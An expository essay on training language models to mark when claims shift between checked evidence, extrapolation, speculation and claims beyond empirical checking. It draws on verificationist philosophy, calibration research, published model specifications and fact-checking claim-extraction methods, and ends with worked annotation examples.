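# Training language models to signal when claims leave empirically checkable ground

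## Confidence, evidence and the limits of what can be checked

A large language model can write a paragraph that contains a measured fact, an inference from it, a guess, and a statement that no measurement could decide, all in the same assured tone. Careful writers mark such changes with a phrase like "the rest is my speculation". A *grounding flag* is any wording or tag a language model uses to mark a change in the kind of evidence behind its claims. Training a model to produce these flags differs from training it to express less confidence, though the two are easy to confuse.

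A model's confidence in a claim is separate from whether the claim can be checked. Suppose someone tosses a coin and covers it with a hand. A sensible model gives heads a probability of 50 per cent, and more computation won't improve that estimate, but anyone can easily check whether the coin landed heads by lifting the hand. In contrast, a model may state that "time is an illusion" in a hundred answers out of a hundred, without a single "perhaps", and a reader who wanted to check the claim would not know how.

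McTaggart (1908) defended the second claim in *The Unreality of Time*, with an argument that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Time* sets out in steps. The argument is that time requires change, and change requires that events be first future, then present, then past. These properties exclude one another, yet every event must have all three. Saying that an event has them at different times only introduces further times with the same difficulty. Philosophers who reject the argument look for a faulty step in it rather than an instrument reading that would refute it, and there is no agreement on what such a reading would be.

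A *claim* is one statement in a text that a reader can assess separately. *Confidence* is the probability a model gives to a claim, whether the model states it or researchers estimate it from the model's behaviour. *Grounding* is the kind of evidence that supports a claim or could settle it. Lowering the confidence in a claim does not improve its grounding. "Time is probably an illusion" may mislead more than "Time is an illusion", because "probably" suggests that somebody has weighed evidence and found that most of it supports the claim.

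### Four grounding levels

Four labels are enough for most purposes, and one museum skeleton can illustrate them all.

| Grounding level | Meaning | A claim about the dinosaur |
|---|---|---|
| Checked | Evidence bears on the claim directly | Its thigh bone is 1.3 metres long |
| Extrapolation | A tested pattern leads from the evidence to the claim | In life it weighed about eight tonnes |
| Speculation | Someone could test the claim in principle, but there is little evidence now | Its tongue was blue |
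| Beyond checking | No observation would settle the claim | It could have lived its whole life one second later, with every other event in history shifted by the same second |

A checked claim can still be false, since a tape measure can test the stated length of the bone whether the figure is right or wrong. The weight is an extrapolation from zoologists' measurements of how leg bone thickness increases with body weight in living animals. The shift by one second comes from Leibniz, who used it to argue against the idea that time exists independently of events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if time did exist independently, the actual history and one that happened a second later would be two different possibilities, although nothing could distinguish them.

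The blue tongue is an example from the philosopher Carl Hempel, in an essay that A. J. Ayer reprinted in the anthology *Logical Positivism* (1959). The tongue rotted tens of millions of years ago, so nobody will ever see it. Hempel still counted the sentence as testable in principle, because anyone can describe the observation that would have decided it. Speculation therefore includes claims that can still be checked, such as one about the covered coin, as well as claims that could only have been checked in the past. A reader may well want to know which kind a claim is, and a flag can include that in a few words.

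A claim's grounding level can change over time, because what nobody can check now may become checkable later. Ayer's example, from 1936, was the claim that there are mountains on the far side of the moon. No rocket could take him there, but he knew what he would have to see. He contrasted it with a metaphysical sentence, "the Absolute enters into, but is itself incapable of, evolution and progress", for which he could imagine no relevant observation. The University of Notre Dame's lecture notes *Verificationism* (2011) reproduce the passage. The claim about the mountains was checked in 1959, when a Soviet probe photographed the far side of the moon.

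What counts as "beyond checking" can also change, though less often. Popper (1957), in *Science*, pointed out that nearly all scientific theories began as myths. His example was Parmenides' unchanging universe, an idea that returned, with an added dimension, in Einstein's physics. Someone who judges that no observation could decide a claim may simply have failed to imagine one that could.

Some sentences combine a claim that can be checked empirically with one that can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that even excellent evidence that the universe had a beginning would leave open whether time began then too or an infinite stretch of empty time came before. A model that writes "the universe had a beginning, and before it there was no time" therefore changes grounding level at the comma. The grounding level of other sentences depends on how they are read. In his introduction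 to *Logical Positivism*, Ayer remarked that McTaggart's thesis that time is unreal is "grotesquely false" if it means that nothing ever happens. Everyday observation refutes the thesis on that reading, but it can't test the subtler reading, on which events happen but their passing from future to past is mere appearance.

Mathematical claims need a separate tag, outside the table, with which a model marks that proof is the test and says whether a proof exists. No observation settles whether there are infinitely many prime numbers, so a strict reading of the fourth label would group that theorem with Leibniz's missing second, even though Euclid's proof settles it conclusively. Claims that only use mathematics stay in the table. For example, whether a bridge will carry forty tonnes depends on the steel as well as on the equations.

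### Philosophical attempts to draw the line

The logical positivists, a movement that formed around the Vienna Circle of philosophers and scientists in the 1920s, used the boundary of what can be checked empirically as part of a test of meaning. Under their *verification principle*, which Hempel formulated with some care in *Problems and changes in the empiricist criterion of meaning* (1950), a sentence can be true or false only if logic alone decides it or experience could test it, at least in principle. Much of traditional metaphysics met neither condition, so the positivists concluded that it stated nothing.

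"Could test" was hard to define. If it means that some finite set of observations would prove the sentence, then "arsenic is poisonous" fails, as do scientific laws, because no finite number of observations covers every case. If it means that observations could refute the sentence, laws pass, but "there is at least one red swan" fails because no finite search can rule out such a bird. Accepting sentences that meet either definition still excludes those that mix "every" with "some", such as "for every question, there is an answer".

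Ayer therefore tried a weaker test, which required only that some observation be relevant to the sentence. In his first precise version, a sentence has meaning if, together with other premises, it entails an observation statement that those premises do not entail alone. Isaiah Berlin saw that every sentence passes this test. For example, "the Absolute is lazy" and the premise "if the Absolute is lazy, then this is red" together entail "this is red", which the premise alone does not entail.

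Ayer's second version restricted the added premises to ones that logic guarantees or that had passed the test independently. The logician Alonzo Church broke it with a single formula, as the University of Notre Dame notes show. Let p, q and r be observation statements, none of which implies another, let s be any sentence at all, and form the compound

(not-p and q) or (r and not-s).

The compound has the form "either (not-p and q) or (r and not-s)", where p, q and r are observation statements and s is any sentence. If p is true, the first half is false, so r follows. Since r does not follow from p alone, the compound passes the test for empirical meaning. If s is true, the second half is false, so q follows. If q does not follow from the compound alone, s passes too, because the only other premise used has already passed. If q does follow from the compound alone, it also follows from "r and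 not-s" but not from r alone, so not-s passes. By this test, every sentence or its denial has empirical meaning.

The verification principle also fails its own test, since it is not a truth of logic and no observation tests it. Looking back in 1959, Ayer thought the Circle had in effect adopted it as a convention. He conceded that the most anyone had proved was that metaphysical statements belong to a different category from scientific hypotheses, historical narratives and the like. It does not follow that they are neither true nor false. With that concession, and with no precise version that worked, the principle lost its standing as a test of meaning. In a postscript to his reprinted essay, Hempel judged that the idea of a sharp line between significant and non-significant sentences had "lost its promise and fertility". He recommended notions that come in degrees, such as predictive power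 and support from the available evidence.

Karl Popper had asked a different question from the start, which was how to separate science from everything else. He said explicitly that an unscientific theory may be important, meaningful and even true. His criterion was *falsifiability*, meaning that a scientific statement must be capable of conflicting with some possible observation. He came to it in Vienna in 1919 through a contrast that bears closely on language models. Einstein's theory implied that stars near the sun would appear slightly displaced during an eclipse, and an expedition could have found that they were not. The psychologist Alfred Adler's theory of inferiority feelings was not exposed to that risk. When Popper described a child's case that did not seem to fit the theory, Adler explained it at once, without having seen the child, and justified this by his "thousandfold experience".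 Popper replied that Adler's experience presumably now included this case as well.

Adler was highly confident in his theory because many cases agreed with it, but no possible case could have contradicted it. A language model that has processed thousands of pages by followers of such a theory may be equally confident for much the same reason, and counting the sentences that agree with the theory would not expose the problem. Popper also held that testability is a matter of degree, since some theories rule out more outcomes than others and so run a greater risk of being refuted.

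The hardest objection to labelling claims one by one comes from Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*. He argued that statements about the world meet the test of experience "not individually but only as a corporate body". Einstein's theory, Popper's own prime example, illustrates the point. According to Lu, in *Handout of Hempel's "Empiricist Criteria of Cognitive Significance"*, the theory predicts nothing about starlight unless it is combined with astronomy, optics, and many statements about the instruments. If the photographs conflict with the prediction, logic alone does not determine which of these to give up. One can keep any statement by changing enough of the others, if necessary by pleading hallucination. By the same reasoning, any statement can be revised, including the laws of logic.

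Quine stopped short of the strongest version of this view, which would make "the evidence for this claim" a confused phrase. He allowed that some experiences would lead anyone to revise only the statement that there are brick houses on Elm Street, along with a few related statements, and leave the rest of science unchanged. Such statements are tied more closely to particular experiences than the highly theoretical statements of physics, logic or ontology, but he insisted that the difference is one of degree.

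A grounding flag only needs to mark a difference of degree. Marking the length of a bone as checked presupposes that tape measures work, but no likely reader would dispute that. The four levels are bands on a continuous scale, and they rely on background assumptions that everyone in the conversation accepts. Some claims will be hard to place near the boundaries between levels, so annotators will need rules for them. This doesn't require the formula that the positivists failed to find, which would sort every possible sentence into sense and nonsense.

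Labels have to attach to single claims, a lesson that carries over from the failed formulas. Hempel noticed that "all swans are white and the absolute is perfect" passes the falsifiability test as a whole, because one black swan refutes it, even though the second half can't be tested. Language models write many sentences like this, and a label on the whole sentence would hide the shift from a checkable claim to an uncheckable one, which a flag is meant to expose.

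### The charge of positivism

Philosophers, theologians and anyone else who takes ethics seriously may suspect that the scheme brings back the verification principle without saying so. It ranks claims by how well observation can check them, and puts "cruelty is wrong" at the far end with claims about the lazy Absolute. The positivists did much the same, and their approach fit naturally with the view that moral statements only express feeling. Many readers will take "no observation would settle this" to mean "you may ignore this". The scheme also fails its own standard, since no observation shows that grounding is what readers most need to know.

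The positivists inferred from "no observation could settle it" that "it is neither true nor false", but flagging a claim doesn't require that inference. A claim can be true even if no observation could settle it, so a model can flag "cruelty is wrong" and still express as much confidence in it as in any other claim. In the flag, the model can also mention what does bear on the claim, such as an argument, a consequence that most people would reject, or a clash with other moral judgements. The flagging scheme is itself a convention, which people can judge by its usefulness. Carnap, a leading positivist, said in *Testability and Meaning* that choosing between stricter and looser requirements of testability is a practical decision.

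This answers the logical charge, but a worry about emphasis remains, because a convention for flagging claims still directs readers' attention. If a model flagged every moral sentence but not the most speculative parts of theoretical physics, readers would learn to distrust ethics for no good reason. On Quine's view, highly theoretical physics is also far from observation, so an even-handed model would flag it too. The wording also matters, because "this is a question for argument rather than measurement" and "this is unverifiable" can mark the same level of checkability but leave very different impressions.

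### How a model produces and qualifies its text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. In the first and longest stage of training, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model gives more probability to the tokens that come next in an enormous collection of writing. This rewards accurate prediction of the wording, whatever evidence the writer had. "Time is an illusion" can become a likely string of words because many people have written it. Models also learn a good deal about evidence, since people write about how they know things, but this training does not require models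 to include that information in what they write.

*Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller set of examples that show the behaviour the developers want, such as answers that flag each change of grounding level, so it depends on good examples. In *reinforcement learning*, the model generates answers, and a person, a program or another model scores them. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This method depends on a good score, which is hard to devise for claims that have no known answer.

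Ordinary language already has ways to qualify a claim. An *epistemic marker* is a word or phrase that shows a speaker's stance towards the truth of a claim, such as "probably" or "I am certain". A *hedge* is an epistemic marker that weakens the speaker's commitment, such as "probably". An *evidential marker* shows where a claim comes from, such as "reportedly", "I infer" or "I saw". Some languages mark this in the verb. In Turkish, *geldi* means that someone came, while *gelmiş* adds that the speaker knows this from hearsay or inference. Evidential markers come closer to grounding than hedges do, but they don't show whether a claim can be checked, since "reportedly" can precede either a rumour that one telephone call would settle or a doctrine about the afterlife.

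Most research on how models qualify their claims concerns *calibration*, which has two meanings in this field. *Factual calibration* is agreement between a model's confidence and the share of its claims that prove true. For example, about 70 per cent of the claims it makes with 70 per cent confidence should be correct. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) says that existing work mainly studies this kind. *Faithful calibration* is agreement between the confidence a model expresses in words and the confidence its behaviour shows. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) stresses how different the two kinds are, since faithful calibration does not depend on whether the claims are correct.

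To measure faithful calibration, researchers compare how confident a claim sounds with how consistently the model answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a measure of each. The first is the probability a reader would give the claim from its wording alone. For the second, researchers ask the model the same question many times and see how often its answers conflict. They score each claim separately. *MetaFaith* (2025), for example, splits an answer that calls Obama an American politician, "possibly born in 1961", into two claims, and only the birth year is hedged. If the model gave 1961 every time, "possibly" would be unfaithful, even though the year is right.

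The claim "There is a 50 per cent chance that it landed heads" does well on both factual and faithful calibration. "Time is an illusion" has no score for factual calibration, because there is no agreed outcome to compare with the model's confidence. It can still get a perfect score for faithful calibration if the model repeats it in all hundred answers, because the completely firm wording then matches the model's complete consistency.

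## Deciding which claims to flag and labelling them

To train a model to produce grounding flags, developers must decide which claims need one and label enough examples for the model to learn from. Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules on how their models should treat uncertainty, but these cover confidence in some detail and barely mention grounding. The labelling scheme therefore has to come from elsewhere, mostly from research on automatic fact-checking.

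### The developers' rules

Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) to help train its Claude models. The document calls for "calibrated uncertainty in claims based on evidence and sound reasoning", even where this conflicts with the position of an official scientific body. It also calls for Claude to convey beliefs with no more or less confidence than it has, which is close to the definition of faithful calibration. A model that always calls time an illusion therefore meets this second standard by sounding certain.

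The rule against deception supports grounding flags better because it covers false impressions created by selective emphasis, technically true statements, and misleading implicature (what a sentence suggests without stating it). A paragraph that presents a measured temperature and a guess about other universes in the same tone can mislead readers into thinking both rest on similar evidence, even if no sentence in it is false or overconfident.

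Askell and colleagues also condemn "epistemic cowardice", meaning deliberately vague or non-committal answers that avoid controversy or placate people. Flags could easily become a new form of it. For example, a model asked whether cruelty is wrong could reply only that no observation settles moral questions, which is accurate but avoids the question. A flag should therefore accompany an answer rather than replace it.

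The constitution also helps show where flags are unnecessary. If a user asks what a tarot card means, Claude can explain it without addressing whether tarot predicts anything, because the context makes clear that the answer is about the practice of tarot. The user can still ask separately about its predictive power. The same reasoning covers the rules of a game, the plot of a novel and the doctrines of a church. Claims within such a framework may be easy to check, since any tarot handbook gives the usual meaning of the Tower. The exemption ends when an answer makes a claim beyond the framework, such as telling the user that the Tower means their marriage will end by spring. Honesty rules also don't apply to what Askell and colleagues call performative assertions, which both the user and the model know do not express the model's own view, such as a persuasive essay the user requested.

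OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told its models to express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, change what the user does. The company listed several types of uncertainty, including one called "inherent world limitations", where the world itself rules out a definite answer. It ranked a confident right answer as the best outcome, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

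Of the two companies' categories, "inherent world limitations" is the closest to the label "beyond checking", but it is broader. It could include both the colour of a dinosaur's tongue, which nobody can check now because the tongue has decayed, and Leibniz's universe shifted by one second, which nobody could ever have distinguished from ours. The ranking doesn't help with either claim, because every rank except "no answer" depends on whether the answer is right.

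The test of whether the user should act differently works well for a drug dose or a tax deadline. It works less well for cosmology, since few people would act differently on learning that other universes are speculative. But the test is about what people should do, and a teacher who would otherwise present the existence of other universes to a class as a finding arguably should act differently.

OpenAI published a revised version of the Spec on 29 October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says that the guidance is now organised around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), that value means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. This summary still emphasises what the model knows and how sure it is. The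 same article reports that OpenAI also retired much of its detailed style guidance. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new Spec with the old one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them philosophically and practically similar.

OpenAI also tests how closely its models follow the Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) released 596 short conversations that test 225 clauses of the Spec as it stood in March 2026. A grading model scores each answer from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counts as compliant. Across the whole Spec, GPT-4o complied in 72 per cent of cases and GPT-5 Thinking, the best of the six models, in 89 per cent. Guo and Wolfe give no separate figure for expressing uncertainty, and one would be very rough, with fewer than three conversations per clause on average.

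For grounding, whether a reader would treat a claim differently if they knew its level is a better test than the user's next action. The reader might look the claim up, stop repeating it as a finding, or start arguing with it. A flag is useful where the level changes and the context has not already made the change obvious. Annotators need to label every claim in the training examples, though, including those that get no flag. Otherwise nobody could tell whether the annotators had judged that an unflagged claim needed no flag or had overlooked it.

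### Splitting a text into claims

Fact-checkers have already worked out much of the procedure. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe Claimify, a method in which a language model extracts factual claims from an answer so that other software can compare each of them with evidence. It goes through the answer sentence by sentence, in three stages:

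1. *Selection* drops any sentence with no verifiable content. If a sentence mixes verifiable and unverifiable content, the model rewrites it to keep only the verifiable part.
2. *Disambiguation* looks for sentences with more than one reading. If readers would probably not agree from the context on which reading is right, the sentence goes no further.
3. *Decomposition* splits what remains into claims that make sense on their own.

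One answer that went through the first stage said that some organisms "are also threatened by human activities" such as logging and mining, and "may not survive much longer without conservation efforts". Claimify kept the claim about threats and deleted the claim about survival as speculative. That suits a fact-checker, who could not look up the second claim. For grounding flags, the deleted claim is the valuable one, because it is where the answer moves beyond what can be checked. Annotators can use the same procedure if they keep both claims and label each.

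A sentence often shifts from checkable claim to interpretation at a participle near its end. In another of the examples, Islamic calligraphy developed various styles over time and across regions, "reflecting the diversity and creativity of Islamic civilization". Historians can check whether the styles developed this way, but the quoted phrase is the writer's interpretation. Language models often produce such endings, and the guidelines that Metropolitansky and Larson gave to their human annotators include several, such as one that describes two states' renewable energy incentives as "highlighting the broader importance of sustainability". An annotator who learns to stop at these participles will catch many of the shifts to interpretation.

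Deciding how finely to split a sentence is harder for fact-checkers than for annotators who label grounding. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" divides into one claim for each state, but Metropolitansky and Larson point out that one could go on to extract "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists", and they see no clear endpoint. Annotators of grounding levels can stop splitting once all the parts would get the same label, so they can leave this sentence whole. A researcher measuring confidence would still need to split it, since a model may be surer about California than about New York.

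Splitting a sentence into separate claims can also remove words that determine a claim's level. When Metropolitansky and Larson reviewed 80 sentences that a model had split, one of the few errors turned "Einstein's recognition that light always travels at a constant speed" into a plain statement about light. The physics is sound, but the same error would reduce "McTaggart argued that time is unreal", which readers can confirm in a library, to "time is unreal", which they can't confirm there. Attributed claims therefore need two labels, one for the report that somebody made the claim and another for the claim itself.

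Sometimes a sentence doesn't show who is speaking. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, John stresses how much executives have supported him over the years, "highlighting the importance of mentorship". The last phrase may mean that John talked about mentorship, or that the writer drew that lesson from John's words. A recording of John could settle the claim under the first reading but would do little to settle it under the second. Claimify discards such a sentence if the context doesn't show which reading is meant. Someone preparing training examples can instead rewrite it both ways and label each version, which gives the model two nearly identical sentences at different levels.

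### Assigning a level

Once the claims are separate, an annotator can place each one by answering these questions in order:

1. Is it a claim at all? Questions and advice ("try to use public transportation") get no level.
2. Would a proof settle it? If so, it gets the separate tag for mathematics.
3. What observation would count for or against it? If nobody can describe one, the label is "beyond checking".
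4. Has anyone made such an observation? If so, the label is "checked", whether the result supports the claim or contradicts it.
5. Does a pattern that has held up in similar cases lead from existing evidence to the claim? If so, the label is "extrapolation", and otherwise it is "speculation".

The annotator should write down the observation or the pattern as well as the label. This makes disagreements easier to resolve and supplies the content of the flag, since "nobody has measured this, but the formula works for living animals" is more useful to a reader than "extrapolation". It also helps keep annotators from calling a claim uncheckable just because they couldn't think of a way to check it. A second annotator should try to describe a relevant observation before a label of "beyond checking" is accepted.

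None of the questions is about how likely the claim is to be true, which gives annotators a simple way to keep their confidence out of the labels. Two annotators who disagree about whether there is life on Jupiter's moon Europa should still be able to agree that a probe could settle the question and that there is little evidence now. Annotators who label the claims they doubt "speculation" and the ones they believe "extrapolation" are recording their own confidence.

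The last step is to measure agreement. A common statistic is Krippendorff's alpha,

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when annotators agree no more than chance would produce. If half the sentences in a collection contain a factual claim and half do not, annotators who label at random will disagree on half of them. An alpha of 0.72 then means that they actually disagree on about 14 sentences in 100.

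Metropolitansky and Larson had three annotators decide whether each of 6,490 sentences from 396 Microsoft Copilot answers contained a verifiable factual claim. Two annotators labelled each sentence in the main round, and agreement reached an alpha of 0.72. Alpha had been 0.44 in a first practice round of nine answers and 0.54 in a second, and the annotators discussed their disagreements after each. In the main round, both annotators were highly confident about 82 per cent of the sentences, and alpha on those was 0.86.

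Those annotators knew the field, had written guidelines with examples, and answered a yes-or-no question. Four levels will probably produce more disagreement, because the boundaries between extrapolation, speculation and "beyond checking" all lie within what the guidelines treat as unverifiable. A version of alpha for ordered categories makes the agreement figure more informative, since it treats a dispute between neighbouring levels as less serious than one between "checked" and "beyond checking". The annotators also need to know the subject, because someone who has never studied cosmology cannot tell that the temperature of the background radiation is a measurement and that inflation is not.

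In the Copilot study, one of the paper's authors made the final decision on disputed sentences outside the practice rounds. That is reasonable when software has to be compared with a single answer. For training a model to flag claims, it seems better to keep both labels where informed annotators still disagree after discussion, because forcing a choice would teach the model a sharper boundary than people who know the subject can find.

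### Where existing schemes draw the line

Which claims a model picks out as "verifiable" depends heavily on its instructions. Metropolitansky and Larson ran several published methods on the same Copilot answers, using the same language model for each. VeriScore, which returns only verifiable claims, found at least one claim in 40 per cent of the sentences, Claimify in 58 per cent, and Factcheck-GPT in about 72 per cent. Two others, which have no instructions for sentences without factual claims, found a claim in more than 96 per cent. The methods also differ in how much surrounding text they show the model, so their definitions may not explain the whole range. A developer who trains a model on "verifiable" claims should still state whose criteria they used.

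The guidelines for the human annotators define a verifiable claim as one that someone can objectively confirm or refute from evidence, and that is specific enough for a fact-checker to know where to look. They exclude opinions, interpretations, generic statements, advice and speculation about the future. The excluded sentences are very different from each other. "AI could lead to advancements in healthcare" is excluded as speculation, and "Technological progress should be inclusive" as opinion. "Leveraging AI is essential for maximizing productivity" is also excluded as opinion, although an economist could test it once somebody said what "essential" means and how to measure productivity. Because that sentence is only vague, it would be more useful to make it precise before labelling it.

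Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, train a model to split its answers into claims and attach a confidence figure to each. They require every claim to be objective, self-contained and independently verifiable. Another model judges whether the claims meet that requirement, and it is instructed to count conditional forecasts as verifiable but not unconditional ones. It would therefore accept "if warming reaches three degrees, the sea will rise by half a metre this century" but reject the same forecast without the condition.

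This makes sense for someone checking facts today, because a conditional forecast can be compared with published projections that make the same assumption. But the bare forecast can be the better grounded of the two, because tide gauges will test it in 2100, while the conditional one may never be tested directly if warming stays below three degrees. Both are extrapolations at present. A forecast is hard to check when it lacks a date or a threshold, or is worded only as something that "could" happen, because hardly any outcome would contradict it. Annotators should look for those features rather than whether a sentence is about the future.

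Liu and Wang's method applies a fixed penalty during training when an answer falls below the required level of verifiability, so the model learns to leave out uncheckable claims. That may be right for a biography, but flags are meant to let a model make such claims openly.

Other researchers have sorted questions instead of claims. Yin and colleagues built SelfAware, a 2023 collection that includes 1,032 questions without a definite answer, sorted into five categories. Amayuelas and colleagues used six categories for their Known-Unknown Questions, also from 2023. Researchers use both collections to test whether models recognise such questions. The table gives an invented example for each category and the grounding level of a typical answer.

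| Collection | Category | Example | Level of a typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfAware | No scientific consensus | Is there life elsewhere in the universe? | Speculation |
| SelfAware | Imagination | What will be the fastest way to travel in 2100? | Speculation |
| SelfAware | Completely subjective | Is the sea more beautiful than the mountains? | Beyond checking |
| SelfAware | Too many variables | How long will fifty dollars last me? | None until the user gives more details |
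| SelfAware | Philosophical | Why does anything exist? | Beyond checking |
| Known-Unknown Questions | Future unknown | Who will win the World Cup in 2038? | Speculation now, checked later |
| Known-Unknown Questions | Unsolved problem | What is dark matter made of? | Speculation |
| Known-Unknown Questions | Controversial | Should cities ban private cars? | Extrapolation about the effects, beyond checking for the "should" |
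| Known-Unknown Questions | False assumption | When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize? | Checked, since he won only one |
| Known-Unknown Questions | Counterfactual | Would war have come in 1914 if the archduke had lived? | Speculation, or beyond checking |
| Known-Unknown Questions | Underspecified | Who is the president? | None until the user names a country |

A question without a definite answer can lead to claims at any of the four levels. The question about Einstein's second prize has no answer, but the right reply is a plain fact. The question about cars needs a reply that changes level partway through. These collections provide good prompts for training examples, but their categories can't be used to label what the model writes.

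Labelling claims by their source comes closer to marking where they leave checkable ground. The 2026 paper *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* does this for AI agents, which are models that use tools such as search engines and email programs. It borrows its categories from the Nyaya school of Indian philosophy, which classifies the ways people come to know things. A claim can come from a tool's direct output, from inference, from somebody else's testimony, or from an absence, as when a search of a mailbox finds no message. Any other claim counts as ungrounded opinion. The software keeps a signed record of every tool call, which the model can't forge, and checks the model's claims against it.

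A program can check a source label automatically, which is a great advantage over grounding levels. But the label doesn't show whether the claim itself can be checked. If an agent finds a web page on which a philosopher calls time an illusion, the correct source label is "testimony", even though no observation would settle the claim. A guess about tomorrow's weather and a guess about the purpose of the universe would both be labelled ungrounded opinion, although only the weather guess can be checked. An agent could usefully give a claim both labels, with the source label showing how the model came to make the claim and the grounding level showing what could establish whether it's true.

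### When a search finds nothing

LLMpedia is an encyclopedia that language models write from memory. Its creators audited 20,092 claims against outside evidence. An audit that large needs a third result besides "true" and "false", because for some claims the search finds nothing either way. Finding nothing doesn't show that a claim is false or that nobody could check it.

Suppose a model states who was mayor of a small town in 1911, but Wikipedia has no article on the town and a web search finds nothing. The claim may still be true, and a clerk with the council's minutes could quickly confirm it. Its grounding level depends on what evidence exists, not on what one search returns. The claim belongs under "checked" if the minutes survive and under "speculation" if every record has been destroyed. An annotator who doesn't know which is the case should write "nothing found" and leave the level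 open. Either way, the claim is checkable in principle, because people at the time could see who the mayor was.

Automatic checkers tend to lose this distinction. When Liu and Wang prepare their training examples, they have a model revise its confidence in a claim according to whether retrieved evidence supports it. Confidence is set above 0.8 for supported claims, at about 0.5 for inconclusive ones, and near 0 for unsupported ones. If the checker counts a claim as unsupported only because no page mentions it, the model learns to treat obscure truths as falsehoods. The reward they use later in training scores each claim only as correct or incorrect, so it can't record that the search found nothing.

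A search can also return evidence about a slightly different claim. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast on electric vehicles in which a guest, John Smith, supports government regulation. If the extracted claim says only that Smith supports regulation, a checker may find a speech in which he opposes regulation of healthcare and label the claim false, even though the original sentence was correct. Annotators therefore need to include the relevant context in each claim before anyone searches for evidence.

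An empty search result is sometimes good evidence. If a name is missing from the Nobel Foundation's list of laureates, the person has not won a Nobel Prize, because the list is complete. For this reason, *Tool Receipts* is right to give absence its own category. The strength of the evidence depends on whether the source would have contained the fact if it were true, and an annotator can record that in a few words.

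The safest practice is to store the result of a search ("supports", "contradicts" or "nothing found") separately from the grounding level. The search result can change whenever somebody searches a better archive, but the grounding level should change only when the available evidence changes or somebody thinks of a new test.

### A passage on cosmology

The following passage, invented for the purpose, goes through all four levels in four sentences.

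> The radiation left over from the big bang has a temperature of 2.725 kelvin. It is almost the same in every direction because the early universe expanded enormously fast in a burst called inflation. Inflation also created countless other universes. All this exists, instead of nothing, because nothingness is unstable.

Splitting the passage produces more than four claims. The opening sentence contains a measurement and, in "left over from the big bang", an explanation of where the radiation came from. The next sentence has an observation before "because" and a theory after it. The last sentence depends on what the writer means by "nothingness". Physicists sometimes use the word for empty space, which still obeys quantum laws and whose stability they can study. The passage contrasts nothingness with everything that exists, including space and the laws, so the context supports the stricter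 reading.

| Claim | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The radiation has a temperature of 2.725 kelvin | Checked | Satellite instruments have measured it |
| It is left over from the big bang | Extrapolation | Well-tested physics leads back from the radiation to a hot, dense early universe |
| It is almost the same in every direction | Checked | Sky maps show variations of about one part in 100,000 |
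| Inflation made it so | Extrapolation (disputed) | The theory fits the pattern of those variations, but nobody has tested physics at such energies |
| Inflation created other universes | Speculation (disputed) | Some versions of a testable theory imply them, with little evidence for those versions |
| Everything exists because nothingness is unstable | Beyond checking | No observation could compare a world with the complete absence of one |

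The passage has more than three labels, but it needs only three flags, one each for inflation, the other universes and the final explanation. Flagging the origin of the radiation would also be accurate, but the evidence for it is so strong that few readers would treat the claim differently because of a flag. Flagging every such phrase would lead to *over-flagging*, marking so many claims that the flag no longer separates one kind from another.

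Inflation is hard to label. Its simplest versions predicted that the variations in the radiation would be slightly stronger on large scales than on small ones, and satellites have measured this pattern. However, the energies involved may have been a trillion times higher than any particle accelerator has reached, so the "tested pattern" that "extrapolation" requires extends only part of the way to them. In 2017 the physicists Anna Ijjas, Paul Steinhardt and Abraham Loeb argued that theorists can adjust inflation to fit almost any observation, which is the complaint Popper made about Adler. Thirty-three physicists signed a reply defending inflation's record of successful predictions. "Extrapolation" seems the better label for the general claim that such an expansion took place, and "speculation" for any particular account of what drove it. Annotators who chose "speculation" for both would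 not be making a mistake that more training could correct.

Other universes raise the question of whether a claim can be tested indirectly. Nobody can visit them, and astronomers have searched sky maps for the circular mark that a collision with one might have left but found no convincing case. The physicists George Ellis and Joe Silk warned in 2014 that accepting such ideas without a way to test them would damage science. Defenders reply that physicists also accept claims about the interior of black holes, from which no signal returns, because a well-tested theory implies them.

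The defenders have a point, but a claim should count as testable through a theory only if the theory can't do without it. Otherwise Hempel's sentence about white swans and the perfect absolute would also count as testable, even though anyone can drop the absolute and keep every prediction about swans. In some versions of inflation, the equations that explain the radiation also imply that expansion continues for ever in most places, so evidence for those versions would count in favour of other universes. The claim that other universes exist therefore belongs under "speculation" for now. If a writer adds universes with no connection to any such theory, the label should be "beyond checking".

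People who accept the strict reading of "nothingness" mostly agree that the explanation of why anything exists gets the last label. The label still allows for progress through argument, which some philosophers think is possible.

Ordering the claims by confidence would have given a different result. One cosmologist might be 95 per cent sure of inflation and another 30 per cent sure, but both could accept the same row of the table.

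### Taste, value and vague praise

Evaluative claims will cause more everyday disagreement than claims about cosmology, because models write so many of them. The guidelines that Metropolitansky and Larson used classify "Basketball is a fun, dynamic game, and an important part of many people's lives" as opinion and generic statement. A survey could still test whether basketball matters to many people, and perhaps whether most players find it fun, but not whether the game deserves its place in their lives. Annotators have to decide which of these the sentence asserts, and the ordinary reading is the more modest claim about people's attitudes.

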